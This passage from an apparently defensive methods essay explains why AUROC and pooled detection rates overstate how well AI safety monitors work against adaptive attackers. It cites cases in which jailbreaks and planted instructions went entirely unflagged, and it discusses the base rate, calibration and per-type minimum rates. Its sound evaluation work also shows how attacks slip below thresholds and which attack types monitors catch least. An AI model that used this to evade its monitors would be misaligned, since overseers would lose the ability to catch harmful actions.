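The two measures can diverge this much because one point on a ROC curve says little about the area under it. The curve never falls as the FPR rises, so a TPR of β at an FPR of α implies only that

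β(1 − α) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − α(1 − β).

A monitor can have an AUROC as high as 0.99 and still detect no attacks at an FPR of 1%. To guarantee that it catches half of the attacks at that FPR, the AUROC must be at least 0.995. At an FPR of 0.1%, the same guarantee requires at least 0.9995. These guarantees apply only to the attack policy used to measure the AUROC.

### Detectors with good AUROCs that failed under attack

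*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) shows that a detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most unsafe cases at a low FPR. The detector clusters the guarded model's activations on safe cases and scores a new case by its distance from the nearest cluster, so it needs no examples of attacks. On a fixed set of harmful requests, toxic text and jailbreaks, it reached an AUROC of 0.937 on LLaMA3-8B and 0.762 on Qwen2-1.5B, two small open language models. At an FPR of 5%, it caught 46% and 29% of the unsafe cases, respectively.

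The researchers then ran an adaptive jailbreak attack on 50 harmful requests, with the detector set to its deployment threshold. The attack succeeded on 49 requests against LLaMA3-8B and 47 against Qwen2-1.5B. The detector flagged none of the 50 on either model. Zero detections in 50 requests is consistent with a true detection rate of up to about 6%, still far below the rates on the fixed set.

Chen and colleagues see no contradiction between the two results. AUROC measures how well the detector ranks unsafe inputs above safe ones on a fixed set, whereas an attacker changes the inputs until they fall below one threshold. The inequality above supports this, since at an FPR of 5% a detector can miss every attack and still have an AUROC of 0.95. However, their attack searched only for prompts that the guarded model would not refuse, and never used the detector's score. The low scores were a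 side effect, and an attacker who aimed for them should do at least as well. The requests also came from a different collection than the fixed test set, which may account for some of the gap.

AUROC also depends on the benign cases. In a harder test, Chen and colleagues added benign text from two sources that the detector had not been trained on. Its AUROC on Qwen2-1.5B was then 0.265, meaning that unsafe inputs usually scored below benign ones. A worst-case percentile is therefore meaningful only for a stated benign population.

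*Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (Mavali, Ricker and colleagues, 2024) measured AUROC on images slightly altered to mislead detectors of AI-generated images. The attack used other detectors to work out the alterations. HIVE, a commercial detector, had an average AUROC of 98.9% on unaltered images and 76.6% on altered ones. Its TPR at an FPR of 5% fell much further, from 99% to 30%. The AUROC alone would suggest that the detector was weakened but still fairly good. The test used only 200 images, but a 69-percentage-point fall in TPR is too large to put down to chance.

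The strongest attack reduced the average AUROC of four academic detectors from 87.5% to about zero. This figure is harder to apply to safety monitors because Mavali and colleagues also altered the real photographs to make them look generated, whereas the worst-case AUROC derived above keeps the benign scores fixed.

### Arguments for and against AUROC without an adversary

Mavali and colleagues chose AUROC as their main measure because it needs no threshold and makes detectors easy to compare. David Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, grants it similar merits before criticising it. It is a single number, and it requires no choices by the user, so everyone gets the same result from the same data. It also stays the same if developers rescale the scores without reordering them, so they can use it to compare a probe that outputs values from 0 to 1 with a text monitor that scores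 out of ten.

McDermott and colleagues also defend AUROC because it treats ranking errors equally. Suppose an attack scores just below a benign case, with no other case between them. Swapping the two raises AUROC by the same amount wherever the pair lies in the ranking. When nobody knows which threshold the operator will use or how harmful each kind of error is, there is no reason to value one correction over another. They also recommend AUROC when missed cases are very harmful, as in early cancer screening, where doctors are likely to choose a low threshold. Missed attacks can do serious harm too, but a monitor that checks all of a company's traffic cannot use a threshold so low that it flags a large share of it.

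For such a monitor, most of the ROC curve is irrelevant. AUROC is the average TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 100%, weighted equally. FPRs up to 1% get only one hundredth of the weight, so going from no detections to perfect detection in that range adds just 0.01. *PSA* gives an example from attacks that extract private data. A method that confidently reveals a secret about one person in a thousand, and guesses for everyone else, is a serious threat. Its AUROC is about 0.5005, the same as for a harmless method that does very slightly better than chance on everyone.

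Hand points out that when two ROC curves cross, one classifier can have the larger AUROC while the other is better at almost every threshold people would use. Crossing is common among classifiers of similar quality. In a comparison he cites, a single classifier was best at every threshold on only one of ten datasets.

Hand's main objection concerns the costs of errors. Choosing a threshold amounts to deciding how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed attack. Let R be the cost of a missed attack divided by the cost of a false alarm, p the base rate, and f₁ and f₀ the densities of attack scores and benign scores. For a smooth ROC curve without dents, the threshold T with the lowest expected cost satisfies

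R = (1 − p) f₀(T) / (p f₁(T)).

An evaluator who does not know R could calculate the lowest loss for each plausible value and take an average. Hand proved that, for a given base rate, 1 − AUROC is proportional to an average of this kind. The weights come from the classifier's own scores, because each threshold counts in proportion to the number of cases that score there. Two classifiers with different score distributions therefore give different weights to the same values of R. But how much worse a miss is than a false alarm depends on the application, not on the classifier. Hand compares this to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then deciding who is taller from the numbers alone.

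The equation for R includes the attack scores, so the weights also change when attackers adapt to an unchanged monitor. In the running example with a base rate of 1%, 76% of the weight for known attacks falls on values of R above 1,000, where one missed attack is worse than a thousand false alarms. For the adapted attacks with mean 1, only 3.5% of the weight falls there. The fall in AUROC from 0.983 to 0.76 therefore reflects changes in both detection and how AUROC weighs missed attacks against false alarms.

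Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that AUROC is coherent as a measure of ranking. They also derive it from expected cost, using the same weights for every classifier. To do this, they replace Hand's assumption that the operator always finds the best threshold, which they consider too optimistic, with a threshold set at the score of a randomly chosen case. This answers the charge of incoherence, but operators don't set monitor thresholds this way. When 99% of cases are benign, about half of these random thresholds would flag more than half of the benign traffic.

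Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve ...*, identify a setting in which AUROC is coherent even by their own criteria. If reviewers can examine a certain share of all cases, but that share is not yet known, the threshold depends on the share instead of on costs. Even then, AUROC gives every share from 0 to 100% equal weight, which they think is seldom if ever appropriate.

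Hand's alternative, the H measure, weights the relative costs in the same way for every classifier. This removes the inconsistency he found, but evaluators still calculate the H measure from a particular set of attacks, so it does not account for adaptation.

### Partial AUROC

A more common repair is to keep only the part of the ROC curve that the operator could use. Statisticians have worked with this partial AUROC since at least 1989. Between FPRs of α and β, its normalised form is the average TPR over that range:

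partial AUROC(α, β) = 1/(β − α) × ∫ TPR(u) du, with u running from α to β.

Measuring AUROC over only part of the false positive rate (FPR) range can reverse a comparison. *Support Vector Algorithms for Optimizing the Partial Area Under the ROC Curve* (2016) gives an example of two scoring functions in which the one with the higher AUROC has the lower partial AUROC between FPRs of 10% and 20%.

In the running example, the partial AUROC from 0 to 1% is about 63% for known attacks and 5.5% for the adapted attacks with mean 1. It is zero for the attack that always scores 1.0 and for the one that always scores 2.3. Unlike the full AUROC, the partial AUROC ranks the attacks in the same order as their detection rates at an FPR of 1%.

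However, the same failure can occur inside the chosen range. Suppose the operator runs the monitor at an FPR of 0.1%, with a threshold of 3.09, and attackers have an attack that always scores 2.9. The monitor misses it every time, but the step in the ROC curve occurs at an FPR of 0.19%, so the partial AUROC from 0 to 1% is 81%, well above the 63% for known attacks. Partial AUROC is also linear in the attack distribution, and the lowest-scoring feasible attack again gives the worst case. If the step for that attack occurs at FPR*, the worst-case partial AUROC from 0 to β is 1 − FPR*/β, or zero if FPR* is larger than β.

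Yang, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Two-Way Partial AUC and Its Properties*, object that a limit on the FPR controls the TPR only indirectly. Their two-way partial AUC counts only the area where the FPR is low enough and the TPR high enough to be useful. This makes sense for diagnostic tests with smooth ROC curves, but against a single worst-case attack the TPR is always 0 or 1, so a minimum TPR rescales the result without adding information.

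Narrow ranges also need a lot of benign data. With 5,000 benign conversations, the range from 0 to 0.1% depends on the five highest scores. A partial AUROC is a reasonable summary when the operator has a range of FPRs in mind but has not chosen one. Once the operator has chosen an FPR, the true positive rate at that FPR is more useful than an average over nearby ones. *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate*, a 2019 paper on medical tests, notes that fixing a single FPR has the practical advantage of yielding one decision rule that people can apply.

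### What AUROC is still good for

AUROC remains useful for comparing monitors early in development, before anyone has chosen a threshold, provided that each monitor is tested against attacks adapted to it. Mavali and colleagues rebuilt one of their detectors on an image model with adversarial training. On unaltered images, the original had an AUROC of 91.4%, compared with 84.4% for the more robust of two rebuilt versions. Under the strongest attack, the original fell to about zero, while the rebuilt version stayed above 70%. An evaluator who used only unaltered images would have picked the wrong detector. The 70% figure may overstate the rebuilt version's robustness, because the attack was not designed specifically for it.

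AUROC can also help to explain why a detection rate has collapsed. Against the attack that always scores 2.3, the TPR is zero but the AUROC is 0.989, which suggests that the monitor still ranks attacks above most benign cases and that a lower threshold might help. Raising the FPR from 1% to 1.1% would catch all of these attacks, at least until the attackers found one that scored lower. To catch the attack that always scores 1.0, the operator would have to accept an FPR of 16%. With a base rate of 1%, that means about 1,570 false alarms for every 100 attacks caught.

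## Does the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate hold up better?

The TPR at a fixed FPR describes a monitor at the threshold where the operator will run it, unlike AUROC, which averages over thresholds that nobody would use. When attackers adapt, the measured FPR still holds because the benign cases have not changed, but the TPR changes with the attacks.

In the running example, a threshold of 2.33 gives an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 75% against known attacks with a mean score of 3. The table shows what happens as attackers lower that mean. The last column gives the FPR the operator would have to accept to catch 75% of attacks again.

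| Mean attack score | TPR at 1% FPR | FPR needed for 75% TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 1% |
| 2.5 | 57% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 37% | 9.2% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 9.2% | 37% |

If the mean attack score falls by 2, lowering the threshold by 2 restores the TPR. The new threshold of 0.33 is close to the average benign score, so the FPR rises to about 37%. Out of a million benign transcripts, the monitor would flag about 370,000 instead of 10,000.

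Something similar happened in the late 1990s, when the US defence research agency DARPA funded tests of intrusion detection systems, which watch computer networks for break-ins. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) reports that detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the systems, without a corresponding rise in false alarm rates. Axelsson suspects this was because the testers had changed the attacks but not the background traffic.

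Cárdenas and Baras (2006), in *Evaluation of Classifiers*, treat the false positive rate and the true positive rate differently. One of their examples concerns wireless devices that break the rules for sharing a channel. An evaluator can learn from data how normal devices behave, but cannot trust an estimate of how cheating devices behave, because a cheater can change strategy during the test.

### When the false positive rate changes too

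An FPR measured on a small sample may be wrong from the start. If the true FPR is α, the chance that n independent benign cases produce no false alarm is (1 − α)ⁿ. For this chance to be 5% or less, n must be at least

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α) ≈ 3/α.

This gives the 59 cases mentioned earlier for an FPR of 5%. To show with 95% confidence that the FPR is at most 1%, an evaluator needs 299 benign cases without a false alarm. For 0.1%, the evaluator needs about 3,000. If any case raises a false alarm, the sample must be larger.

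Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, set the thresholds of six monitors on 51 safe responses. One false alarm in 51 is already about 2%, so a target false positive rate (FPR) of 1% allows none. Even with none, the true FPR could be as high as 5.7% (one-sided 95% confidence bound). On 483 other safe responses, the monitors set for 1% had FPRs between 0.2% and 6.8%. When set for 5%, all six exceeded the target, with FPRs between 5.6% and 19.0%, possibly because they shared the same 51 responses and an unrepresentative sample can push every threshold in the same direction.

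Guan and colleagues report the observed FPR next to each TPR. At the 5% FPR setting, one probe caught 98.6% of harmful responses with an observed FPR of 19.0%, while a text monitor called Qwen3Guard caught 96.8% with an observed FPR of 5.6%. Comparing only the TPRs would make the probe look slightly better, despite its much higher FPR. The safe responses were also unusual because they were harmless answers to jailbreak prompts. If failed attacks count as benign, the FPR, like the TPR, depends partly on the attackers.

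An FPR measured on a large sample holds only for the kind of use the sample came from. Alfano and colleagues set their probe's threshold for an FPR of 5%, then ran it on other data at the same threshold. It flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions but 5.73% of 750 harmless requests about cybersecurity. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained a probe on all but one of 17 collections of prompts, tested it on the one left out, and found an even wider range. At a single threshold, the FPR was 0.4% on a collection of general instructions and 17.4% on emails from the energy company Enron. If an operator's customers began using a model for email instead of general questions, false alarms could multiply even without an attacker.

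Low FPRs are especially sensitive to such drift. If the mean benign score in the running example rises from 0 to 0.5, the FPR at a threshold of 2.33 rises from 1% to 3.4%. At a threshold of 3.09, it rises nearly fivefold, from 0.1% to 0.48%.

Evaluators can build some drift into their tests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a validation set whose short benign prompts are unrelated to coding and a test set whose short benign prompts are all about coding. Operators can also monitor for drift after deployment. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), a detector flagged a change in the inputs in 694 of 800 trials without raising an alarm on a matching stream of unchanged inputs. Such an alarm is a reason to check the threshold, but someone still has to collect new benign cases to reset it.

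Attackers can also raise the FPR deliberately. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes attacks that make a safeguard block legitimate users, either by using specially written prompts or by tampering with its training data. A benign sample collected before such an attack cannot be used to estimate how often the attack would succeed. But most attackers want to get their own requests through, and blocking other people's requests does not help them do that.

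### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even when a measured FPR of 1% is accurate, almost all of the monitor's alarms can be false. Suppose that ten of a million transcripts contain attacks. A monitor with a TPR of 75% at that FPR catches 7.5 of them on average and raises about 10,000 false alarms. Reviewers would have to read about 1,300 flagged transcripts for every attack they found.

Bayes' rule gives the ratio of real to false alarms. With a base rate of p,

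real alarms / false alarms = (TPR / FPR) × p / (1 − p).

In this case a flag multiplies the odds of an attack by 75, but those odds start at about 1 in 100,000. Since the TPR cannot exceed 100%, the FPR must be no higher than about p, here 0.001%, for at least half of the alarms to be real. The operator could make half of them real by raising the threshold to about 5.1, but the monitor would then catch only 1.8% of known attacks.

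Axelsson calls neglecting this arithmetic the base-rate fallacy. He imagines a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. If a detector caught 70% of intrusions and raised a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000, 58% of its alarms would be real. If it raised a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, even if it caught every intrusion. He concludes from research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships that most people would lose faith in a device by the time half of its alarms were false, though nobody had tested this for intrusion detection when he wrote.

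How serious the problem is depends on what a flag does. If it only sends a request to a second, more careful classifier, 10,000 false alarms in a million may be acceptable. But even at the final stage, a low FPR can produce far more false alarms than real attacks. Alfano and colleagues report that one text monitor flagged none of the 3,217 coding sessions, but they calculate that its FPR could still be as high as 0.12%, or 1,200 false alarms in a million sessions. The Anthropic system that flags 0.05% of traffic would flag 500 of a million transcripts. If ten of the million were attacks, at least 98% of the flags would be false. That may be tolerable if each flag withholds one answer, but not if it closes an account.

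Adaptation increases the number of flagged transcripts reviewers must read per attack caught. Against the adapted attacks with mean 1, the monitor raises the same 10,000 false alarms but catches 0.92 attacks on average, so reviewers read about 10,900 flagged transcripts per attack caught. Attackers also decide how often they attack, which changes the base rate. An operator can therefore predict the number of alarms much better than the number of real attacks among them. Cárdenas and Baras suggest plotting the TPR against the share of alarms that are false, with a separate curve for each plausible base rate. This shows the effect of an uncertain base rate, but the TPRs still come from a particular set of attacks.

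### Counting actions, transcripts or accounts

DARPA wanted intrusion detection systems with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. McHugh, in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), a critique of the tests that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran for the agency, objects that DARPA had to specify "0.1% of what". A system that examines each network packet by itself makes far more decisions than one that follows a whole connection. The testers counted sessions for every system, whether or not it made its decisions by session.

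McHugh calls this the unit-of-analysis problem. He argues that the denominator of the FPR should be the number of decisions the system made on harmless data. Those decisions are hard to count when a system first discards traffic that cannot contain an attack. If the discarded packets count as correct decisions, the FPR falls even though the number of false alarms stays the same.

The DARPA goal of a 0.1% FPR was also too lenient for the people who had to respond to alarms. McHugh considers a million units, with an intrusion in one of every 50,000. At the goal FPR, a system that catches every intrusion raises 20 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. If staff can handle 100 alarms a day and expect up to five real ones in a day's million units, the FPR must be no more than 0.0095%, less than a tenth of the goal.

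The same ambiguity affects monitors for AI agents. Suppose a monitor has an FPR of 0.1% per action, each transcript contains 50 actions, and each account produces ten transcripts. If errors are independent, the monitor falsely flags 4.9% of harmless transcripts and 39% of harmless accounts. But one person's tasks tend to resemble each other, so false alarms would probably cluster on fewer accounts, and those users would be falsely flagged much more often than average.

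The unit also affects the TPR, because a transcript with many harmful actions counts as caught if the monitor flags any of them. Alfano and colleagues count harmful passages for the TPR and whole benign transcripts for the FPR. They chose transcripts for the FPR because one false flag can interrupt a harmless session. This is reasonable, but the result isn't directly comparable with that of a monitor whose TPR and FPR both count passages.

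A small unit of analysis can also leave some attacks out of the measurement. In the DARPA tests, a system had to score each session before examining the next, so, as McHugh points out, it could not go back and label an earlier session when a later one revealed an attack that spanned both. Evaluating transcripts one at a time leaves the same gap if an attacker can split a task across several.

Lincoln Laboratory later plotted false alarms per day instead of a percentage. This is useful for planning how many reviewers to hire, but the figure depends on the amount of traffic as well as the quality of the detector. McHugh notes that altering the timestamps on the same data could change the result by any amount. Cárdenas and Baras ask designers to state the unit of analysis and the expected likelihood of an attack. An operator who also knows the daily volume can calculate the number of false alarms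 from the FPR.

### Low false positive rates in privacy research

Privacy researchers adopted the TPR at a low FPR for reasons similar to those in monitoring, then found a weakness in it. Their standard test is membership inference, where an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained a model on patients with one disease, an attacker who learns that someone's record was in the data also learns that the person has the disease.

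In this test the attacker runs the detector. A true positive is a record that the attacker correctly identifies as training data, and a false positive is an outside record that the attacker mistakes for training data. A high true positive rate at a low false positive rate is therefore bad for the defender.

Many early papers on membership inference reported only how often the attacker guessed correctly on an equal mix of members and non-members. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) object that average accuracy has the same weakness as AUROC. An attack that exposes one person in a thousand with certainty can score no higher than a harmless one that barely beats chance on everyone.

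An attack can also have good average accuracy without reliably identifying any member of the training data. One simple published attack guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's error on it is small. It was 60% accurate on a standard image classifier, but its TPR was 0% at an FPR of 0.1%, and it did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%. Of the 1% of images that the attack rated most likely to be in the training data, only 48% were in it.

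Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the TPR at FPRs of 0.1% or lower, together with a ROC curve on logarithmic axes. On ordinary axes, FPRs from 0 to 0.1% take up a thousandth of the width, which is too little to read. Logarithmic axes give the range from 0.01% to 0.1% as much room as the range from 10% to 100%. They also built a stronger attack, which trains many models with and without a given record and checks which group the target model resembles more. At low FPRs, this attack identified ten times as many members as earlier attacks.

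Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, object that the true positive rate (TPR) at a fixed false positive rate (FPR) is still an average over people. Their example is a deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame", which publishes whether one particular person's record was in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. That person has no privacy, since an attacker can identify the record with a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0%.

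Now suppose that an evaluator tests the defence on a dataset D, half of which, chosen at random, is the training data. For every record except the exposed one, the attacker can only guess, so members and non-members are equally likely to be named. The exposed record is in the training data half of the time, and when it is, it makes up 2/|D| of the members. On average it therefore adds only 1/|D| to the gap between the two rates:

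TPR ≤ FPR + 1/|D|.

With 50,000 records, the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% is at most 0.102%, which looks like nearly perfect privacy. Adding more protected records makes the result look even better but doesn't help the exposed person.

Real datasets have a milder version of this problem. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models trained on random halves of the CIFAR-10 images to measure the risk to each image separately. At an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR was 4% over all images but 99.9% for the most vulnerable image. Even the average over the 500 most vulnerable images was only 63%.

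Training thousands of models for every evaluation would take too much computation, so the researchers insert "canaries", records designed to be as exposed as the most vulnerable real ones. Mislabelled images work well as canaries for an ordinary classifier, because a model gives the wrong label mainly when it has memorised the image. With 500 of these canaries, 64 models were enough to come close to the result for the most vulnerable image.

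Aerni and colleagues re-tested five privacy defences, adapting the attack and the canaries to each. At an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR was from two to more than 50 times as high on the canaries as on a random sample of images. The ranking of the defences also changed. A defence that trains its final model only on synthetic images looked like the most private of the five on random images, but attackers identified 72.2% of its canaries, the second-worst result.

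Finding the most exposed records took some knowledge of each defence. One defence trains several models on overlapping parts of the data and uses them to train a final model. Mislabelled images alone gave a TPR of 13.8% against this defence. When each mislabelled image also had a near-duplicate in the data, the TPR rose to 52.7%, because the wrong label leaked through the model's predictions on the similar image. An evaluator who reused the same canaries for every defence would have missed most of this leakage.

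### Detection rates for each attack type

Like AUROC, a monitor's pooled TPR is a weighted average over attack types, so it can hide a weakness against one of them. With 1,000 equally common types, missing every attack of one type lowers the TPR by only 0.1 percentage points. Whoever assembles the test set chooses the weights, but attackers can use a different mix of attacks.

Fomin reports separate detection rates for several kinds of attack. The table compares two Meta text classifiers with his probe at its stricter threshold. It leaves out a mixed category and attacks on tool-using agents, which the two classifiers could not process.

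| Attack type | PromptGuard 2 | LlamaGuard | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 59.5% |
| Instructions planted in outside text | 37.3% | 27.4% | 53.1% |
| Extraction of hidden information | 100% | 15.2% | 68.7% |
| Lowest of the four | 36.7% | 15.2% | 53.1% |
| FPR on benign prompts | 0.4% | 3.0% | 3.7% |

On a test set with 90% harmful requests and 10% extraction attempts, LlamaGuard would have a pooled TPR of 89%. If the shares were reversed, its pooled TPR would be 23% at the same threshold. LlamaGuard has the highest TPR of the three monitors on harmful requests, which its developers trained it to detect, but the lowest minimum TPR across categories. PromptGuard 2 runs at a much lower FPR than the others, so the table does not show which monitor would be best at equal FPRs.

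The rate for each category is also an average. At its lower threshold, Fomin's probe caught 90.8% of the prompts in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench, though both are collections of harmful requests. A single rate for harmful requests would hide that difference. His tests measure how well detection carries over to unfamiliar data, and he notes that they do not measure robustness to attackers who adapt.

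The recorded Gray Swan attacks show a similar gap between the average success rate and the results for individual goals. With the probe of Alfano and colleagues, only 0.56% of all attempts succeeded without a flag, but 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours the attackers tried to produce still had at least one unflagged success, down from 77 without the probe. The difference arises partly because the attackers made many attempts at each behaviour. Still, the operator has little protection against someone who wants one of those 16 behaviours, even though the attackers failed at the other 72.

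The privacy argument for looking at the worst case rests on fairness to individuals, since protecting everyone else does not help the person whose record leaks. The operator of a monitor may reasonably care about total harm instead. An average weighted by the harm and frequency of each attack type would then make sense if those frequencies stayed fixed, but attackers can switch to the type that the monitor handles worst. Because patients with unusual medical records have no such choice, the case for reporting the minimum is in this respect stronger for monitors than for privacy.

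An attacker's goal limits which attacks they can switch to. Someone trying to steal passwords can change the wording or method of an attack, but gains nothing by asking for help with a different crime. The relevant minimum is therefore the lowest true positive rate among methods that serve the same goal. If a monitor catches 95% of password thefts by one method and 20% by another, 20% is the better guide to how well it catches password thieves who can switch methods. A weakness against an unrelated crime belongs in a separate line of the report.

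Setting a threshold is simpler for monitors than for membership inference. Aerni and colleagues set a separate threshold for each record, because an attacker can learn how a model normally behaves on that record. A monitor usually applies one threshold to every case, before anyone knows whether the case is an attack or which type of attack it is. The evaluator can therefore choose the threshold that gives a fixed FPR on benign cases and compare the TPRs of all attack types at that threshold.

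The minimum measured rate across attack types tends to be too low, because it is the lowest of many noisy estimates. Suppose a monitor catches exactly 75% of every attack type, and an evaluator tests 20 types with 20 independent attacks each. The lowest of the 20 measured rates will be about 56% on average. Evaluators should report the number of attacks behind each rate and re-test the apparent worst type on new attacks before treating it as a real weakness.

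The minimum TPR over known attack types can also be far too high, since it covers only the types that someone thought to include. In the running example, the evaluator could divide the known attacks into any number of types without learning that adapted attacks would lower the TPR to 9.2%. The canaries in the privacy study worked because the researchers designed them for each defence. Similarly, an evaluator can use knowledge of how a monitor works to search for the attack type it catches least often, and report the TPR on those attacks separately from the pooled rate.

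## Can a monitor's probabilities stay calibrated against an attacker?

An operator can use a suspicion score only to rank cases, but can also use a probability of harm to decide which cases are worth reviewing. If missing an attack is 100 times as bad as doing a needless review, a case is worth reviewing when the probability of an attack is about 1% or more. This rule works only if the monitor is well calibrated, and attackers can make it less so by changing their attacks or how often they attack.

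### What a score implies about harm

Bayes' rule gives the odds that a case with score s is an attack. With a base rate of p, and with f₁ and f₀ again standing for the densities of attack scores and benign scores,

odds of an attack = p / (1 − p) × f₁(s) / f₀(s).

The second fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how common the score is among attacks with how common it is among benign cases. Attackers influence p by how often they attack and f₁ by which attacks they use, but they do not control f₀.

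In the running example, the likelihood ratio for known attacks is e^(3s − 4.5), or 90 at a score of 3. With a base rate of 1%, the odds of an attack are 90/99, which is the 48% probability given earlier. At the same score, the probability would be 91% if the base rate rose to 10%, and only 8% if it fell to 0.1%. An operator who learned the new base rate could correct for it, because the likelihood ratio would not change. Schirmer and colleagues describe a monitoring method that recovers the likelihood ratio from a classifier's probability by dividing out the base rate.

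New attacks are harder to correct for, because the operator would need to know how the monitor scores them. When the mean attack score falls to 1, the likelihood ratio becomes e^(s − 0.5). The table compares the monitor's probabilities, which still assume known attacks, with the true ones. The base rate is 1% throughout.

| Score | Monitor's probability | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.6% |
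| 1 | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 48% | 11% |
| 4 | 95% | 25% |

The monitor's probabilities are now too high above a score of 2 and too low below it. The monitor gives cases flagged at the threshold of 2.33 an average probability of 28%, but only about 9% of them are attacks. Over 10,000 cases, its probabilities add up to about 55 attacks when there are 100. The low probabilities do more harm, because an operator who wants to review every case at 1% or above would start at a score of 1.5 when they should now start at 0.5. They would leave unreviewed the 38% of adapted attacks that score in between.

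The usual summary of calibration, expected calibration error, captures little of this. To calculate it, an evaluator groups cases by stated probability, finds the gap in each group between the average probability and the share of harmful cases, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Here the adapted attacks raise the error from zero to only 0.9 percentage points, because nearly all cases are benign and have low probabilities. A monitor that gave every case a probability of zero would have an error of 1 point. When attacks are rare, evaluators should therefore check calibration separately for flagged and unflagged cases.

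### Forecasting against an adversary

Statisticians have studied calibration against an adversary since the 1980s, usually using weather forecasts as the example. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that forecasters whose beliefs obey the laws of probability must expect to be well calibrated in the long run. That expectation can still be wrong, and Dawid doubted that any such forecaster could be calibrated for every possible sequence of wet and dry days.

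No deterministic forecasting method can guarantee calibration, a result that *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) credits to Oakes and Dawid. Oakes (1985) gave a one-page proof in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*. Suppose an adversary controls the weather and knows each day's forecast x. The adversary sets the chance of rain to x + ½ if x is at most ½, and to 1 − x otherwise. After a forecast of 30% the chance of rain is 80%, and after a forecast of 80% it is 20%. The forecast never equals the actual chance of rain, so on days with the same forecast, the frequency of rain settles at a different value from the one forecast.

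Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a forecaster who randomises can. A simplified example shows why randomising helps. Suppose that the forecaster uses only multiples of 10%. So far, days with a forecast of 30% have had four more wet days than they should, and days with a forecast of 40% have had four fewer. If the forecaster says 30% again, the adversary can make it rain, which increases the first error by 0.7. If the forecaster instead tosses a coin between 30% and 40%, there are two possibilities:

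- If it rains, either the first error grows by 0.7 or the second shrinks by 0.6, so the total grows by 0.05 on average.
- If it stays dry, either the first error shrinks by 0.3 or the second grows by 0.4, so the total again grows by 0.05 on average.

The adversary gains very little whichever outcome it chooses, and a finer set of percentages reduces that gain. This works only if the adversary has to choose the outcome before seeing the result of the forecaster's randomisation. In *Faster online calibration without randomization*, Gupta and Ramdas (2022) describe the usual adversary as one who sees everything the forecaster does except the randomisation. According to *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (2026), Foster and Vohra's bound on the total error over T forecasts grows in proportion to T^(2/3). The bound on the average error per forecast therefore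 shrinks tenfold when the number of forecasts grows a thousandfold.

The adversary in this theory is stronger in one respect than a monitor's attacker, who controls only the harmful cases. To make 80% of the cases at some score harmful, an attacker would have to submit four harmful cases for every benign one at that score. A monitor can also use the current input to set its probability, while the forecaster can use only the past. Even so, the guarantee is of little use to a monitor's operator, for two reasons.

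### Calibration without detection

A monitor that gives every case a probability equal to the base rate is perfectly calibrated and cannot tell an attack from a benign case. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for an attack, 0 for a benign case), penalises such a monitor. Lower scores are better, and the score splits into two parts:

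Brier score = calibration error + refinement error.

The first part, calibration error, is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the frequency of attacks among cases given that probability. The second, refinement error, is the average of q(1 − q), where q is that frequency. It is small when the monitor sorts cases into groups that are almost all attacks or almost all benign. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) illustrates the difference with a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates correctly between 100% and 0%, and another always says 50%. Both have zero calibration error, but the first has a refinement error of 0 and the second has 0.25.

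The same split for the running example, with a base rate of 1%, gives:

| Monitor | Calibration error | Refinement error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives 1% | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Running example, known attacks | 0 | 0.0051 | 0.0051 |
| Running example, adapted attacks | 0.0008 | 0.0097 | 0.0105 |

After the attackers adapt, the monitor has a slightly worse Brier score than one that always gives 1%. If the operator somehow learned the new attack scores and corrected every probability, the score would fall only to 0.0097. Most of the damage is to refinement, which recalibrating can't repair. Foster and Vohra's guarantee covers only the calibration error, which even a useless monitor can keep at zero.

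### Missing labels

The guarantee also requires the forecaster to learn each day whether it rained, an assumption that *Approachability, Regret and Calibration* calls crucial. An operator who reviews flagged cases finds out which of them were attacks, but usually learns nothing about the rest. *Apple Tasting* (2023) studies this kind of feedback, in which a learner sees the true label only after predicting 1. A monitor with this feedback gets no labels for the attacks it misses, where its probabilities are too low.

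The operator can get some of these labels by reviewing unflagged cases at random. In the running example, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged cases would contain about 2.5 attacks on average before the attackers adapt and 9.2 afterwards. That is enough to raise suspicion if the reviewers recognise the attacks. If only one case in 100,000 were an attack, the sample would almost certainly contain none.

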